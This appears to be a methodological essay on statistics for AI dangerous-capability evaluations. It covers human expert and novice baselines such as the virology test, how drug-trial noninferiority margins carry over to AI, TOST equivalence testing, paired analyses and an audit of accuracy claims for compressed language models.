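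For the human baseline, each virologist answered questions matched to the methods they had named as areas of expertise. According to AI Frontiers, the virologists had not written or reviewed those questions. Zhang and colleagues, whose team included SecureBio staff, report that the virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and their own colleagues. Zhang and colleagues later gave 60 of the questions to ten novices, mostly from the humanities and social sciences.

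| Who took the test | Score | Share of virologists beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% | |
| Virologists, in their own areas | 22.1% | |
| Novices with AI models | 27.7% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |

The last column is the fairer comparison. The models' percentage scores cover the whole test, but SecureBio calculated the share of virologists each model beat using only the questions each virologist had answered. Matching questions to the virologists' specialisms also gave them a better chance than random questions would have, although people can misjudge their own expertise.

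The scores look low partly because the marking is strict. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a test-taker must select every true one and no false ones. If a question has five statements and a virologist judges each correctly 74% of the time, the chance of getting all five right is 0.74⁵, or about 22%. On the same simplified assumption, the novices' score corresponds to about 55% per statement, barely better than guessing, and o3's to about 85%. o3's score was twice the virologists', but its accuracy per statement was only about 11 percentage points higher.

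The experts scored 17 points higher than the novices, which is good evidence of assay sensitivity. The evidence would be better if the two groups had worked under the same conditions. The novices had up to 90 minutes per question, which should have helped them, but no bonus for doing well. SecureBio had also already discarded the questions that non-experts found answerable, so the novices' low scores were partly a result of how the questions were chosen. The experts' score is therefore more informative than the novices', because the filter would also have kept impossible questions, and the experts would have failed those too.

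The design supports the conclusion that, by spring 2025, the best model gave better answers than most virologists who worked alone, for half an hour at most, on written questions about their own methods. This is a finding of superiority over the average virologist, which is stronger than a parity claim. It does not extend to the best virologists, since about 6% still beat o3, or to a team. SecureBio's author, a virologist, recalls seeking advice from several colleagues when experiments failed, which the baseline did not allow. The test also does not measure skill with laboratory equipment. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) consider VCT much more informative than two other common biology tests but doubt that such questions can show how much a model would help an amateur.

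The main remaining doubt is about the answer key. Specialists average only 22% in their own areas, which is unsettling. SecureBio explains that each answer is the consensus of a few virologists, and that individual experts were worse than the leading models at identifying that consensus. It also found that AI models consistently disagreed with the key on some questions. Separate results for the questions on which reviewers agreed most strongly would show how much of o3's lead comes from knowing virology and how much from predicting a panel's answers.

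### Why baselines age

A human baseline describes particular people, questions and tools at one time, and all of them change. The questions in VCT have already changed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the full test as 279 questions and reports the language model's score on only the 107 without images. Beam's score isn't directly comparable with the virologists' 22.1%, because the two results come from different sets of questions.

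Human experts' performance with AI tools is also changing quickly. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to repeat an experiment from early 2025 in which AI tools had made experienced software developers 19% slower. The new study began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

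METR itself called these data unreliable, because a growing share of developers had refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this problem worse. The missing people and tasks were probably those that AI would have helped most, so METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than measured.

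Developers who agree to work without AI may no longer be good at it. The essay *Cyborg evals* imagines a task that took an engineer eight hours without AI in 2024 and now takes 20. Those numbers appear to be illustrative, but a slowdown is plausible. A model would then seem to reach expert level partly because the experts had got worse. The essay proposes comparing people who use the current generation of AI with people who use the next one.

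That comparison is easier to run and closer to how people now work, but it measures only the latest gain. If the reference point rises with each generation, a series of small gains can hide a large total increase in capability, which one practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called the "boiling frog" problem. Uplift results may also become outdated as users gain practice. Another interviewee expected a complete beginner to gain little from a model at first, and perhaps a good deal more after six months.

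Evaluators need both an old expert baseline and a new one. OpenAI's framework compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Evaluators can no longer recruit people who work as they did then, so they should preserve recorded results from unaided experts, along with the exact tasks and conditions. To test whether a model can replace the experts an attacker could hire today, they should let the experts use their usual AI tools. When evaluators reuse an old baseline, they should also give some of its tasks to a few new experts. If the new scores differ clearly from the old ones, there is no single expert level to compare the model with.

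## Setting the margin

The margins of 5, 10 and 15 points in the earlier examples were arbitrary, and an evaluator who is free to pick any margin can reach almost any conclusion. Drug regulators base the margin on evidence. They estimate how much better the established drug is than a placebo, then decide how much of that benefit a new drug may lose. Evaluators of AI can use the gap between experts and novices in a similar way, but they have to change parts of the method because they are measuring a dangerous capability rather than a benefit.

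### How drug regulators do it

The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) uses two quantities. M1 is the full effect that the established drug can be relied on to have over a placebo. M2 is the largest loss of that effect that is medically acceptable. M2 normally serves as the margin. It can never be larger than M1, because a new drug that fell short of the old one by M1 might have no effect.

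One of the guidance's examples is reteplase, a treatment for heart attacks. The established drug was streptokinase, the clot-dissolving drug mentioned earlier. Its pooled placebo-controlled trials showed that it lowered the death rate by about 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval whose lower end was 2.1. The FDA used 2.1 as M1, in case the estimate was too high. A replacement had to keep at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. A trial comparing the two drugs ruled out an increase in the death rate that large, and the FDA approved reteplase.

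M1 comes from data and M2 from judgement, and the FDA is stricter about M1. It would rarely accept a drug whose trial failed to rule out a loss of M1, but it might accept one shown to keep 48% of the benefit instead of the planned 50%. EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, objected to M2 in its comments on the FDA's 2010 draft. It called the choice of a fraction subjective and often poorly understood, and argued that ruling out a loss of M1 should be enough to show that a drug works. The FDA kept M2 in the final version, reasoning that patients in these trials give up a treatment known to help them, so a replacement shouldn't lose most of the benefit.

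M2 is commonly set at half of M1, partly because, as the FDA acknowledges, requiring a new drug to keep more of the effect would often make trials impractically large. In *Non-inferiority trials*, a review for doctors, Scott (2009) reports that for serious outcomes many experts would allow a loss of no more than 50% of the effect, and preferably no more than 20%.

A new drug that passes such a test has been shown to work, but the FDA warns that the result only rarely means the drug is equivalent or similar to the old one. Evaluators who borrow the method should be equally careful about claiming that an AI "matches" human experts.

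### Old evidence and drifting standards

Most noninferiority trials have no placebo group, so researchers must estimate M1 from earlier studies and assume that the established drug still works as well as it did in them. The FDA calls this the constancy assumption, and it often fails. ACE inhibitors reduced deaths from heart failure when doctors added them to the treatments of the time, but patients now also take newer drugs, and nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors reduce deaths as much when added to those.

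Sometimes the earlier evidence is too inconsistent to support any margin. Five of six large trials of aspirin after a heart attack found fewer deaths with aspirin than with a placebo, but the largest trial found slightly more. When the FDA pooled all six, the interval ran from a 31% reduction in the risk of death to an 8% increase. The FDA concluded that a trial could not use aspirin as the comparator for this purpose. Similarly, if experts beat novices on some versions of a test but not on others, evaluators have no reliable gap to derive a margin from.

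Standards can also drift, because a noninferior drug may be slightly worse than the one it replaces and may then become the comparator for the next drug. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, by Everson-Stewart and Emerson, describes how a series of such trials can end with researchers declaring a useless or harmful drug effective. How fast standards drift depends partly on the choice of comparator and on how good the new drugs tend to be.

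The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose experts succeed at 60% of tasks and novices at 20%, and the margin is 15 points. A model that succeeds at 50% passes as a match for experts. Because experts are expensive, evaluators then compare the next model with this one instead. If each new model is 10 points worse than the last, the fourth to pass is no better than a novice. In uplift studies, drift leads to the "boiling frog" problem described earlier. With a margin of 6 points, six successive models could each add 5 points over the one before, and none would count as providing material uplift, although together they add 30 points. Evaluators can avoid both problems by comparing every new model with the original comparison group.

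### From placebo and drug to novice and expert

To carry the method over, put novices in the place of the placebo and experts in the place of the established drug. M1 is then the lower end of the interval for the gap between them, and the margin is the part of M1 that a model may lose:

Δ = (1 − share to be kept) × M1

In the example above, experts lead novices by 40 points. With about 150 independent attempts in each group, the lower end of the 95% interval for that lead is about 30 points, so M1 is 30.

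| Share of the experts' lead to be kept | Margin | What the study must show if experts score 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 15 points | The model's true rate is above 45% |
| 80% | 6 points | The model's true rate is above 54% |

Using the lower end of the interval makes the margin stricter than it looks. If the true gap is 40 points, a model that scores 15 points below the experts has kept 62% of their lead, rather than half. A smaller baseline study would make the margin stricter still. With 50 attempts in each group, the lower end would be about 22 points, so keeping half would give a margin of 11.

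According to the European Medicines Agency's draft guideline, a trial that compares a new drug, an existing drug and a placebo is the best design scientifically but often hard to justify ethically. Giving a placebo to someone with a serious illness is usually unethical when an effective drug exists. Giving a novice a test harms nobody, so evaluators can compare the AI, experts and novices in the same study whenever they have the resources. They then don't have to assume that an old gap between experts and novices still holds.

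Researchers should still measure the gap between novices and experts again in each study. If novices now score 45% because their search engine gives them AI-written answers, the gap has shrunk from 40 points to 15. A 15-point margin set for the earlier gap would then be as large as the whole difference between a novice and an expert.

Measuring the gap in the main study creates a difficulty, because the margin is supposed to be fixed before anyone sees the data. One solution is to run a pilot study first and derive the margin from that. Another is to fix only the share in advance. A model keeps more than half of the experts' lead if

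model − experts + ½ × (experts − novices) > 0

which means that it scores above the midpoint between novices and experts, here 40%. Suppose a model scores 50%, with 150 attempts in each of the three groups. Its lead over the midpoint is 10 points, with a 90% interval from 2 to 18, so it passes. With the fixed margin of 15 points it would fail, because the interval for its difference from the experts runs from −19 to −1.

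The FDA calls the drug-trial version of this second approach the synthesis method. It accepts the method for M2 but generally wants a fixed margin for M1, partly because a fixed margin is stricter, which allows for changes since the earlier trials. That reason applies much less when all three groups are in the same study.

### Where the analogy breaks

Regulators can reasonably reject a drug that keeps less than half of the established benefit, because it is a poor substitute. But a model with half of the experts' advantage over novices may already be dangerous. In the example, such a model succeeds 40% of the time, which is twice as often as a novice, but it doesn't match experts under either margin.

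A model that scores below experts may also be more useful to an attacker than its score suggests. Skilled people are scarce and few of them would help with an attack, whereas anyone with access to a model can run it repeatedly. If the attempts were independent and the user could tell when one had worked, three attempts at 40% would give a 78% chance of at least one success, compared with 60% for an expert who tries once. Repetition does not help with some tasks, because a failed attack may alert the defenders or use up rare materials. But a finding that a model does not match experts never shows that the model is safe. A claim about whether it gives people material uplift is separate and needs its own margin.

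Using the lower end of the interval means that more uncertainty about M1 leads to a smaller margin. In drug trials, this protects patients from an ineffective drug, but when the claim is that a model matches experts, it makes the claim harder to establish and so delays the safeguards that the claim would trigger. Evaluators still need an upper limit on the margin, because with a margin above 40 points the average novice would match the experts too, and M1 is a sensible limit. Below it, they can choose a generous margin and describe the result accurately, for example as "keeps at least half of the experts' lead over novices". This is a weaker claim than "matches experts", but it could still be a good reason to add safeguards.

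### Which way is cautious

Suppose the interval for a model's success rate minus the experts' runs from −13 to +3 points. In a separate uplift study, the interval for the success rate of people with the model minus that of people without it runs from −1 to +13 points.

| Margin | Model compared with experts | People with the model compared with people without it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | Matches experts | No material uplift |
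| 6 points | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

The 15-point margin produces an alarm in one column and an all-clear in the other. In comparisons with experts, a wide margin is cautious because it makes a match easier to establish and a shortfall harder. In uplift studies, a wide margin is lax because it makes "no material uplift" easier to establish and "material uplift" harder. A developer that uses the same margin for both kinds of study, perhaps for consistency, will be cautious in only one of them.

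The gap between experts and novices is also the wrong starting point for an uplift margin. If 20% of novices succeed without a model, a 15-point margin treats a rise to 35% as too small to matter, although 75% more people succeed. The closest parallel is a trial of a drug's safety, which the European Medicines Agency's draft covers but the FDA's 2016 guidance does not. To show that a drug doesn't raise the risk of a side effect too much, researchers base the margin on how large an increase would be acceptable. An uplift margin would likewise depend on how many more people could be allowed to succeed.

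### Differences and ratios

Researchers can state a margin as a difference, such as 5 percentage points, or as a ratio, such as 1.5 times the original rate. The choice matters much more when success is rare than when about half of people succeed. If 2% of people can do a hazardous task with the internet alone, a 5-point margin for "no material uplift" allows the rate to reach 7%, or three and a half times as many successes. A ratio of 1.5 would allow only 3%. In comparisons with experts, a margin in points can become meaningless. If experts succeed 10% of the time and the margin is 15 points, a model that fails every task would still count as matching them.

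A trial of ximelagatran, a drug meant to replace warfarin for preventing strokes, had this problem. According to Scott, the researchers chose a margin of 2 percentage points a year and expected 3.1% of patients on warfarin to have a stroke or a similar event each year. Only 1.2% did, so the margin allowed the rate on ximelagatran to reach 3.2%, more than two and a half times the rate on warfarin. The observed rate on ximelagatran was 1.6%, and the researchers concluded that it was as effective as warfarin.

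The FDA analysed the same trial using risk ratios. Six earlier trials implied that going without warfarin would multiply the risk by at least 1.9, and requiring ximelagatran to keep half of warfarin's effect gave a margin of about 1.38. The confidence interval for ximelagatran compared with warfarin ran from 0.91 to 2.12. Because the upper end was above 1.9 as well as 1.38, the trial had not even shown that ximelagatran was better than a placebo.

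The FDA advises using whichever measure is likely to stay constant between studies. In trials of heart disease, a drug tends to prevent a similar proportion of deaths even as the overall death rate falls, so ratios work better. The FDA switched to ratios for drugs like streptokinase after reteplase. In antibiotic trials, where the effects are large, researchers commonly use a difference of 10 to 15 percentage points.

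A ratio is undefined if nobody in the comparison group succeeds, and extremely imprecise if only one or two people do. The result also depends on whether the ratio counts successes or failures. If a model succeeds 96% of the time and an expert 98%, the model has about 2% fewer successes but twice as many failures. AI developers have not settled on one approach. In judging written plans, Anthropic has used uplift ratios and Amazon has used a 10% rule. Whichever form evaluators choose, they should work out in advance what the margin would allow if the comparison group did much better or worse than expected.

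### Using the differences between experts

A margin can also be based on how much experts differ from each other. If one expert can stand in for another despite some disagreement, a model that disagrees with experts no more than they disagree with each other should be acceptable too. This method is attractive when the experts' opinions are the only answer key. It also avoids recruiting novices, but it can produce a margin so wide that novices would pass.

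*Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing of Automated Neonatal Seizure Detection* (Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues, 2025) tested several versions of this idea. Doctors look for seizures in newborn babies by reading recordings of brain activity, and they often disagree. Developers of several AI systems say their systems detect seizures as well as experts do, but they have used different tests to support the claim. To find out which tests work, the researchers simulated 116 sets of 30 readers, with between one and 29 experts in each set. The rest were non-experts who marked too many seizures, marked too few or made errors in both directions. Each reader then took the place of the AI, and a good test would pass the experts and fail the others.

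The researchers scored each test by how often it classified readers correctly, giving more weight to sets with more experts. A test that passed everyone would score 0.656.

| Test | Score | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Margin from the widest differences between pairs of readers | 0.658 to 0.690 | Nearly all non-experts passed |
| Replaces at least one reader without too much loss of agreement | 0.658 to 0.662 | Nearly all non-experts passed |
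| Replaces every reader without too much loss of agreement | 0.731 to 0.817 | Too many experts failed |
| Replaces readers without too much loss of agreement on average | 0.964 to 0.993 | Little |

The first test fails because the two readers who differ most determine the margin. The ten security engineers in the earlier example solved between 30 and 80 of 100 tasks. If the margin were the largest difference between any two of them, 50 points, a model that solved only one task would count as matching their average.

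The most successful test uses Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much a group of readers agree beyond chance. The test replaces each reader in turn with the AI, recalculates kappa and averages the changes. The AI passes if the lower end of the confidence interval for the average change is above the negative of the margin. When Kljajic and colleagues applied this test to a real seizure detector from 2019, the detector failed because the lower end was −0.176, below the limit of −0.077. An earlier study had found the same detector noninferior to experts by a different criterion. The detector also passed a test that requires only that two confidence intervals overlap, which is more likely when the intervals are wide.

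These results come mostly from simulated readers, whose errors are simpler than those of real people, and Kljajic and colleagues say the tests may behave differently elsewhere. The best test also has a weakness. Its margin is the margin of error in the readers' own agreement, so it depends on the amount of data as well as on how much experts differ. The margin would be wide in a study with few recordings and close to zero in one with a great many, even though the size of a harmless difference is the same in both.

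But the researchers' way of checking a test is useful for any margin. Before applying the test to a model, evaluators can treat some experts and novices as if they were models and see who passes. If most novices pass, the margin is too wide or the test doesn't separate the two groups.

### Expert judgement and risk models

Evaluators can also ask specialists what shortfall would stop a model from replacing an expert, or what increase in success would worry them. Specialists know things that a test score leaves out, such as which mistakes are easy to correct. But their answers may vary widely, and people who want a particular result can choose whom to ask. Five of the 11 members of the committee that set ximelagatran's margin worked for the company developing the drug. Scott recommends using a published consensus of experts wherever possible, so that researchers and sponsors don't decide alone.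 He cites a review of 162 noninferiority and equivalence trials from 2003 and 2004, in which 93% had set a margin in advance but only 20% had justified it. An AI developer should at least collect the specialists' answers before anyone tests the model, and publish each answer.

A risk model starts from the harm and works back to the margin. In a simple version,

Δ = tolerable extra successes a year ÷ (attempts a year × chance that success on the test means success in reality)

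Suppose 100 people a year would attempt an attack, and one in ten of those able to pass the test could carry it out. If society would tolerate at most one extra successful attack every two years, the margin is 0.5 ÷ (100 × 0.1), or 5 percentage points. This approach suits uplift better than the others do because it bases the margin directly on how much additional harm is acceptable. Google's threshold for weapons already refers to expected harm.

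The formula's inputs are very uncertain, though. If 1,000 people would make the attempt, the margin falls to half a point, and no affordable study could test a margin that small. The formula also leaves out people who would never have tried without the model. A risk model is still worth building because, like the earlier cost calculation, it shows which assumptions people disagree about. If plausible assumptions give margins from half a point to 5 points, a developer that picks 5 should have to defend that choice.

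### A preset margin in breast screening

Medical researchers already test AI against specialists in this way. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. For half of the women, two radiologists read each breast scan, as is standard. For the other half, AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each scan and helped them spot cancers. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The trial's plan allowed this rate to be up to 20% higher with AI than with standard reading.

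There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly showed noninferiority. The p-value for a difference was 0.41, which on its own could not show whether the two methods were similar. With half as many women and the same rates, p would still have been far above 0.05, but the interval would have reached about 1.3 and the trial would have failed to show noninferiority. Using a ratio also mattered, because a margin of one percentage point would have allowed nearly seven times as many interval cancers as in the standard group.

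The Swedish trial tested radiologists working with AI, whereas a parity claim is about a model on its own. A review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, describes a closer case, the ScreenTrustCAD trial. AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as standard reading (interval 0.93 to 1.04), and its researchers counted this as noninferior. The interval would satisfy a margin of 10% but not 5%, so anyone who chose between those margins after seeing it could have reached either conclusion. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages setting or changing a margin at that stage, because researchers would struggle to prove that the data didn't influence them.

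## Testing for noninferiority and equivalence

Once researchers have fixed a margin, they can test against it with almost the same arithmetic as an ordinary significance test. The ordinary test divides the observed difference by its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an estimate from the true value. A noninferiority test checks whether one thing is worse than another by less than the margin, so it adds the margin to the difference first. Let d be the model's true success rate minus the experts', and let d̂ be the difference that the study observes. The null hypothesis is that d is −Δ or lower, and the test statistic is

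z = (d̂ + Δ) / standard error

If z is at least 1.645, the one-sided p-value is at most 0.05, and the researchers can conclude that the model matches the experts.

An equivalence test also has to rule out a model that is better by Δ or more. The usual method is TOST, short for "two one-sided tests", which uses two statistics:

z_lower = (d̂ + Δ) / standard error

z_upper = (d̂ − Δ) / standard error

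Researchers can claim equivalence if z_lower is at least 1.645 and z_upper is at most −1.645. They usually report only the larger of the two p-values, because if that one is below 0.05, so is the other. To show that a model gives no material uplift, they need only the upper test, where d is now the uplift. When they compare average scores in small samples, they replace 1.645 with a slightly larger value from the t distribution.

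### The same gap in two studies

Suppose two studies both find that a model scores 3 points below experts, and both set a margin of 5 points in advance. The smaller study has about 540 independent attempts each from the model and the experts, which gives the difference a standard error of 3 points when success rates are near 60%. The larger study has nine times as many attempts, which reduces the standard error to 1 point.

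| | Smaller study | Larger study |
|---|---|---|
| Observed difference | −3 points | −3 points |
| Standard error | 3 points | 1 point |
| p-value for any difference | 0.32 | 0.003 |
| 90% interval | −7.9 to +1.9 | −4.6 to −1.4 |
| z for noninferiority | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| p-value for noninferiority | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Result | Inconclusive | Matches experts |

The smaller study fails the margin test because it can't exclude a shortfall of almost 8 points. The larger study passes, since it shows that the model is worse than the experts, but by less than 5 points. It also establishes equivalence, because the upper end of its interval is far below +5. Someone who looked only at the ordinary test would get the opposite impression, that the model equalled the experts in the smaller study and fell short of them in the larger one.

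*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a primer for psychologists, lists four possible outcomes when researchers test for both a difference and equivalence. The results can show only equivalence, only a significant difference, both, or neither. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of Lakens's online textbook, gives an example in which carrying heavy boxes lowers people's mood by 0.32 points and the equivalence margin is 0.5. With 15 people per group, the results show neither a difference nor equivalence, but with 200 per group and the same averages, they show both.

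Many people find it hard to accept that a result can be both "different and equivalent". The FDA describes a similar case, in which a new drug is significantly worse than the old one but still meets the noninferiority standard. EFSPI complained that, under the FDA's draft guidance, identical results could lead to conclusions of both inferiority and noninferiority. The confusion comes mostly from the word "noninferior", which sounds like "not worse" but means "not worse by more than the margin". An evaluator with the larger study's results should say that the model is slightly worse than experts, by less than 5 points.

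### Why high power doesn't rescue the ordinary test

Some researchers defend a finding of "no significant difference" by citing their study's power. If the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the margin and found no significant difference, they infer that the true difference is probably smaller than the margin. Drug companies long used this argument to show that two versions of a drug delivered the same amount to the bloodstream. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) showed that, under this approach, greater precision can prevent a study from establishing equivalence.

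In Schuirmann's example, the margin is 20 units and the observed difference in a small trial is 10. If the standard error is 6, the difference is not significant and the estimated power is above 80%, so the companies' method declares the two versions equivalent. If the standard error is 2, the same difference is significant, so the method does not declare equivalence, even though this result is much better evidence that the true difference is below 20. TOST gives the opposite result in both cases. In a trial of this size, it requires the observed difference to be about 1.8 standard errors below the margin. The actual gap of 10 units is 1.7 standard errors in the imprecise trial and 5 in the precise one.

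The power argument also has an unpredictable error rate. Many users assumed that their chance of wrongly declaring equivalence was 5%, because they ran the ordinary test at the 5% level. Schuirmann calculated that this chance could reach 6% in a trial with about 12 participants and 9.6% in one with about 42, and that the maximum approaches 20% as trials grow. In very precise studies the error rate falls almost to zero, but then versions that really are equivalent also rarely pass. A developer that reports "no significant uplift, with 80% power" is using the same argument, when it could use the same data to test directly whether the uplift is below the margin.

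### Choosing between 90% and 95% intervals

The noninferiority test gives the same answer as the confidence interval because z is at least 1.645 exactly when

d̂ − 1.645 × standard error ≥ −Δ

The left-hand side is the lower end of the 90% interval. The upper test works the same way, so researchers who run TOST at the 5% level can check whether the whole 90% interval lies within the margins. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, a guide to equivalence testing, calls the two methods "a single decision expressed two ways".

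Running both tests at the 5% level keeps the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence to at most 5%, not 10%, because the true difference can't be below −Δ and above Δ at the same time. If the model is worse than the experts by Δ or more, the researchers wrongly declare equivalence only if the model wrongly passes the lower test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The same reasoning applies to the upper test if the model is better by Δ or more. Using a 95% interval would reduce the maximum error rate to 2.5%.

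Drug regulators usually want that lower rate. By convention, a trial against a placebo uses a two-sided test at 5%, which gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. The FDA applies the same standard to noninferiority trials because they too are meant to show that a drug works, and a false conclusion could put an ineffective drug on the market. In a draft guideline, the European Medicines Agency asks for 95% intervals in equivalence comparisons as well. But the FDA accepted a one-sided test at 5% when it approved tenecteplase, another treatment for heart attacks. The upper limit for the ratio of death rates was 1.104, below the margin of 1.14.

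In the invented example, the larger study would barely pass at the 2.5% significance level, since its 95% interval runs from −4.96 to −1.04. For AI, as in the earlier cost calculation, the level should depend on which mistake is worse. A level of 2.5% suits a claim of no material uplift that would let a developer drop safeguards, while 5% or more may suit a parity claim that would trigger them.

### When successes are rare

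The usual standard error is unreliable when samples are small or success rates are close to 0% or 100%. Suppose none of 30 people succeed at a hazardous task with the internet alone, and one of 30 succeeds with a model's help. The usual formula gives a 90% interval of −2 to +9 points for the difference, which would support a claim of "no material uplift" if the margin is 10 points. Newcombe's method, which is more reliable when successes are rare, gives −5 to +14. That interval extends past the margin, so the trial is inconclusive.

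If nobody in either group succeeds, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. The confidence interval then shrinks to a single point and would satisfy any margin, however few people took part. Evaluators who expect low success rates should therefore use a method designed for small samples. They should also choose it before they see the data, as the European Medicines Agency asks drug companies to do, because the choice of formula can decide the result.

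### When the model and the experts attempt the same tasks

If the model and the experts attempt the same tasks, some of the variation in their scores comes from the tasks themselves and affects both sides. A paired analysis removes it by looking only at the tasks on which they disagree. Let b be the share of tasks that only the model solves and c the share that only the expert solves. The difference in success rates is b − c, and for n tasks with one attempt from each side, its standard error is

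√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

Suppose that experts solve 600 of 1,000 tasks and a model solves 570. The model alone solves 45, and the experts alone solve 75. The paired standard error is 1.1 points, and the 90% interval runs from −4.8 to −1.2, so the model meets a 5-point margin. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would give a standard error of 2.2 points and an inconclusive interval from −6.6 to +0.6.

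Pairing helps here because the model and the experts disagree on only 12% of tasks. If their successes were independent, they would disagree on about 49%, and pairing would bring no gain. The tasks that are hard for a model may differ from those that are hard for people, so evaluators should measure the disagreement in a pilot study before counting on a large gain.

When several experts attempt each task, researchers can subtract the experts' success rate on that task from the model's and analyse those differences. But if the same few experts attempt every task, the result still depends heavily on who they are, and adding more tasks does not solve that problem.

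### An audit of compressed language models

Compression makes a language model cheaper to run, often by storing the numbers inside it less precisely. Developers commonly say the loss of accuracy is negligible, which is an equivalence claim. A developer that tested a model for dangerous capabilities and then released a compressed version might rely on such a claim instead of repeating the tests. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 of these claims from research papers, developers' descriptions of their models and software companies' documentation.

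None of the 16 claims had a margin that its source had set in advance. Ten included no number, and the other six included a measured result, such as the percentage of its original score that a compressed model kept. None of the sources released answers to the individual questions behind its claim, so outside researchers could not run a paired test.

The number of questions was less of a problem. Of the 11 claims Singh could assess, ten were based on enough questions to have at least an 80% chance of passing TOST with a 2-point margin if compression had made no difference to accuracy. The other claim, from the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ, was based on 1,838 questions. Singh estimated that it needed 2,010, but 1,838 would have been enough if the assumed rate of disagreement had been slightly lower. Singh had to estimate these rates from other compressed models because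 none of the sources reported them. Most of the sources probably already had enough data for a worthwhile equivalence test.

Singh also compared GPTQ with another method, AWQ, by using each to compress the same models. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 1,000 school mathematics problems and averaged 74.3% with GPTQ and 73.7% with AWQ over five runs. The GPTQ version alone was right on 9.1% of problems, and the AWQ version alone on 8.5%.

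For a single run with these rates, the paired standard error is 1.3 points. With a 2-point margin, TOST gives p = 0.14 and the 90% interval runs from −2.8 to +1.6 points, so the result is inconclusive. The ordinary test gives p = 0.66, which many people would mistake for proof that the methods are equally good. The interval also leaves out the uncertainty from the random sample of text that both methods use during compression. In five of eight comparisons, changing the sample changed which method scored higher.

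Most of the 1,707 published test results for compressed models that Singh collected were inconclusive. Among 1,398 results for older models compressed by volunteers, 5% passed TOST with a 2-point margin, 27% showed a significant difference, and about 69% did neither. Among 309 newer results from one company, 17% passed, 6% showed a significant difference, and 78% did neither. Many of these tests had few questions.

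In 145 cases the compressed model had the same score as the original, but in 128 of those it got different questions right. On one set of 198 questions, 34 right answers became wrong and 34 wrong answers became right. The ordinary test for a difference in scores gives p = 1, but the 90% interval for that difference extends about 7 percentage points either side of zero.

Without pairing, these comparisons would typically have required between 2.3 and 14.7 times as many questions, depending on the test. Evaluators shouldn't expect as large a benefit from pairing a model with human experts, because a model and a human are far less alike than two versions of one model.

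### Changing the claim after the results

An evaluator who has shown that a model matches experts can then test whether it beats them without using a stricter significance threshold. If the interval runs from +1 to +9 points, it is above both the margin of −5 and zero, so the model passes both tests. If the model is really worse than experts by the margin or more, the second test adds no risk of error, because the model can't pass it without also wrongly passing the first. If the model matches experts but is no better, only the second test can produce a false claim.

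Yee, in *From Non-Inferiority to Superiority*, quotes older European guidance that allowed this step for the same reason. The European Medicines Agency's draft replacement allows the step only if the researchers planned both tests in advance and controlled the overall error rate. These conditions address trials that measure several outcomes, where an unplanned extra test could raise the chance of a false claim.

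Switching in the opposite direction, from superiority to noninferiority, is harder. Suppose a developer runs a trial to look for uplift, finds no significant effect, and then claims that there is no material uplift. It would have to choose a margin after seeing the interval. The smaller of the two invented studies, for example, fails with a 5-point margin but passes with an 8-point one. The European Medicines Agency says that this switch is rarely acceptable once a trial has begun. Apart from the missing margin, the researchers may not have guarded carefully enough against mistakes that make groups look alike.

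The developer can still publish the interval and accurately report that the smaller study's data rule out a shortfall of more than 8 points. Saying that the model matches experts would be inaccurate, because nobody decided beforehand that a shortfall of 8 points was too small to matter.

Singh's audit shows how much a margin taken from results can change the conclusions. With the 2-point margin, one claim rested on too few questions. When Singh instead used the largest difference each source had reported as the margin for that source, five claims rested on too few. Singh later withdrew that analysis because no one had adopted those measured differences as a standard.

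### Several tasks at once

Dangerous-capability evaluations often include several tasks, and whether researchers need a stricter significance threshold depends on how they combine the results. If the model has to match experts on every task, researchers can test each task at the 5% level. If the model falls short on one task by the margin or more, they will wrongly claim an overall match only if that task passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. TOST needs no correction for the same reason, since both of its one-sided tests must pass.

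If material uplift on any one task would count as dangerous, each extra task raises the chance of a false alarm. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tasks. OpenAI used it in its 2024 biology trial. The table assumes that the results for different tasks are independent.

| Tasks | Chance that all pass, if each has a 90% chance | Chance of a false alarm on at least one, without correction | Power to detect danger on a given task, with correction |
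|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 80% |
| 5 | 59% | 23% | 56% |
| 10 | 35% | 40% | 46% |
| 20 | 12% | 64% | 37% |

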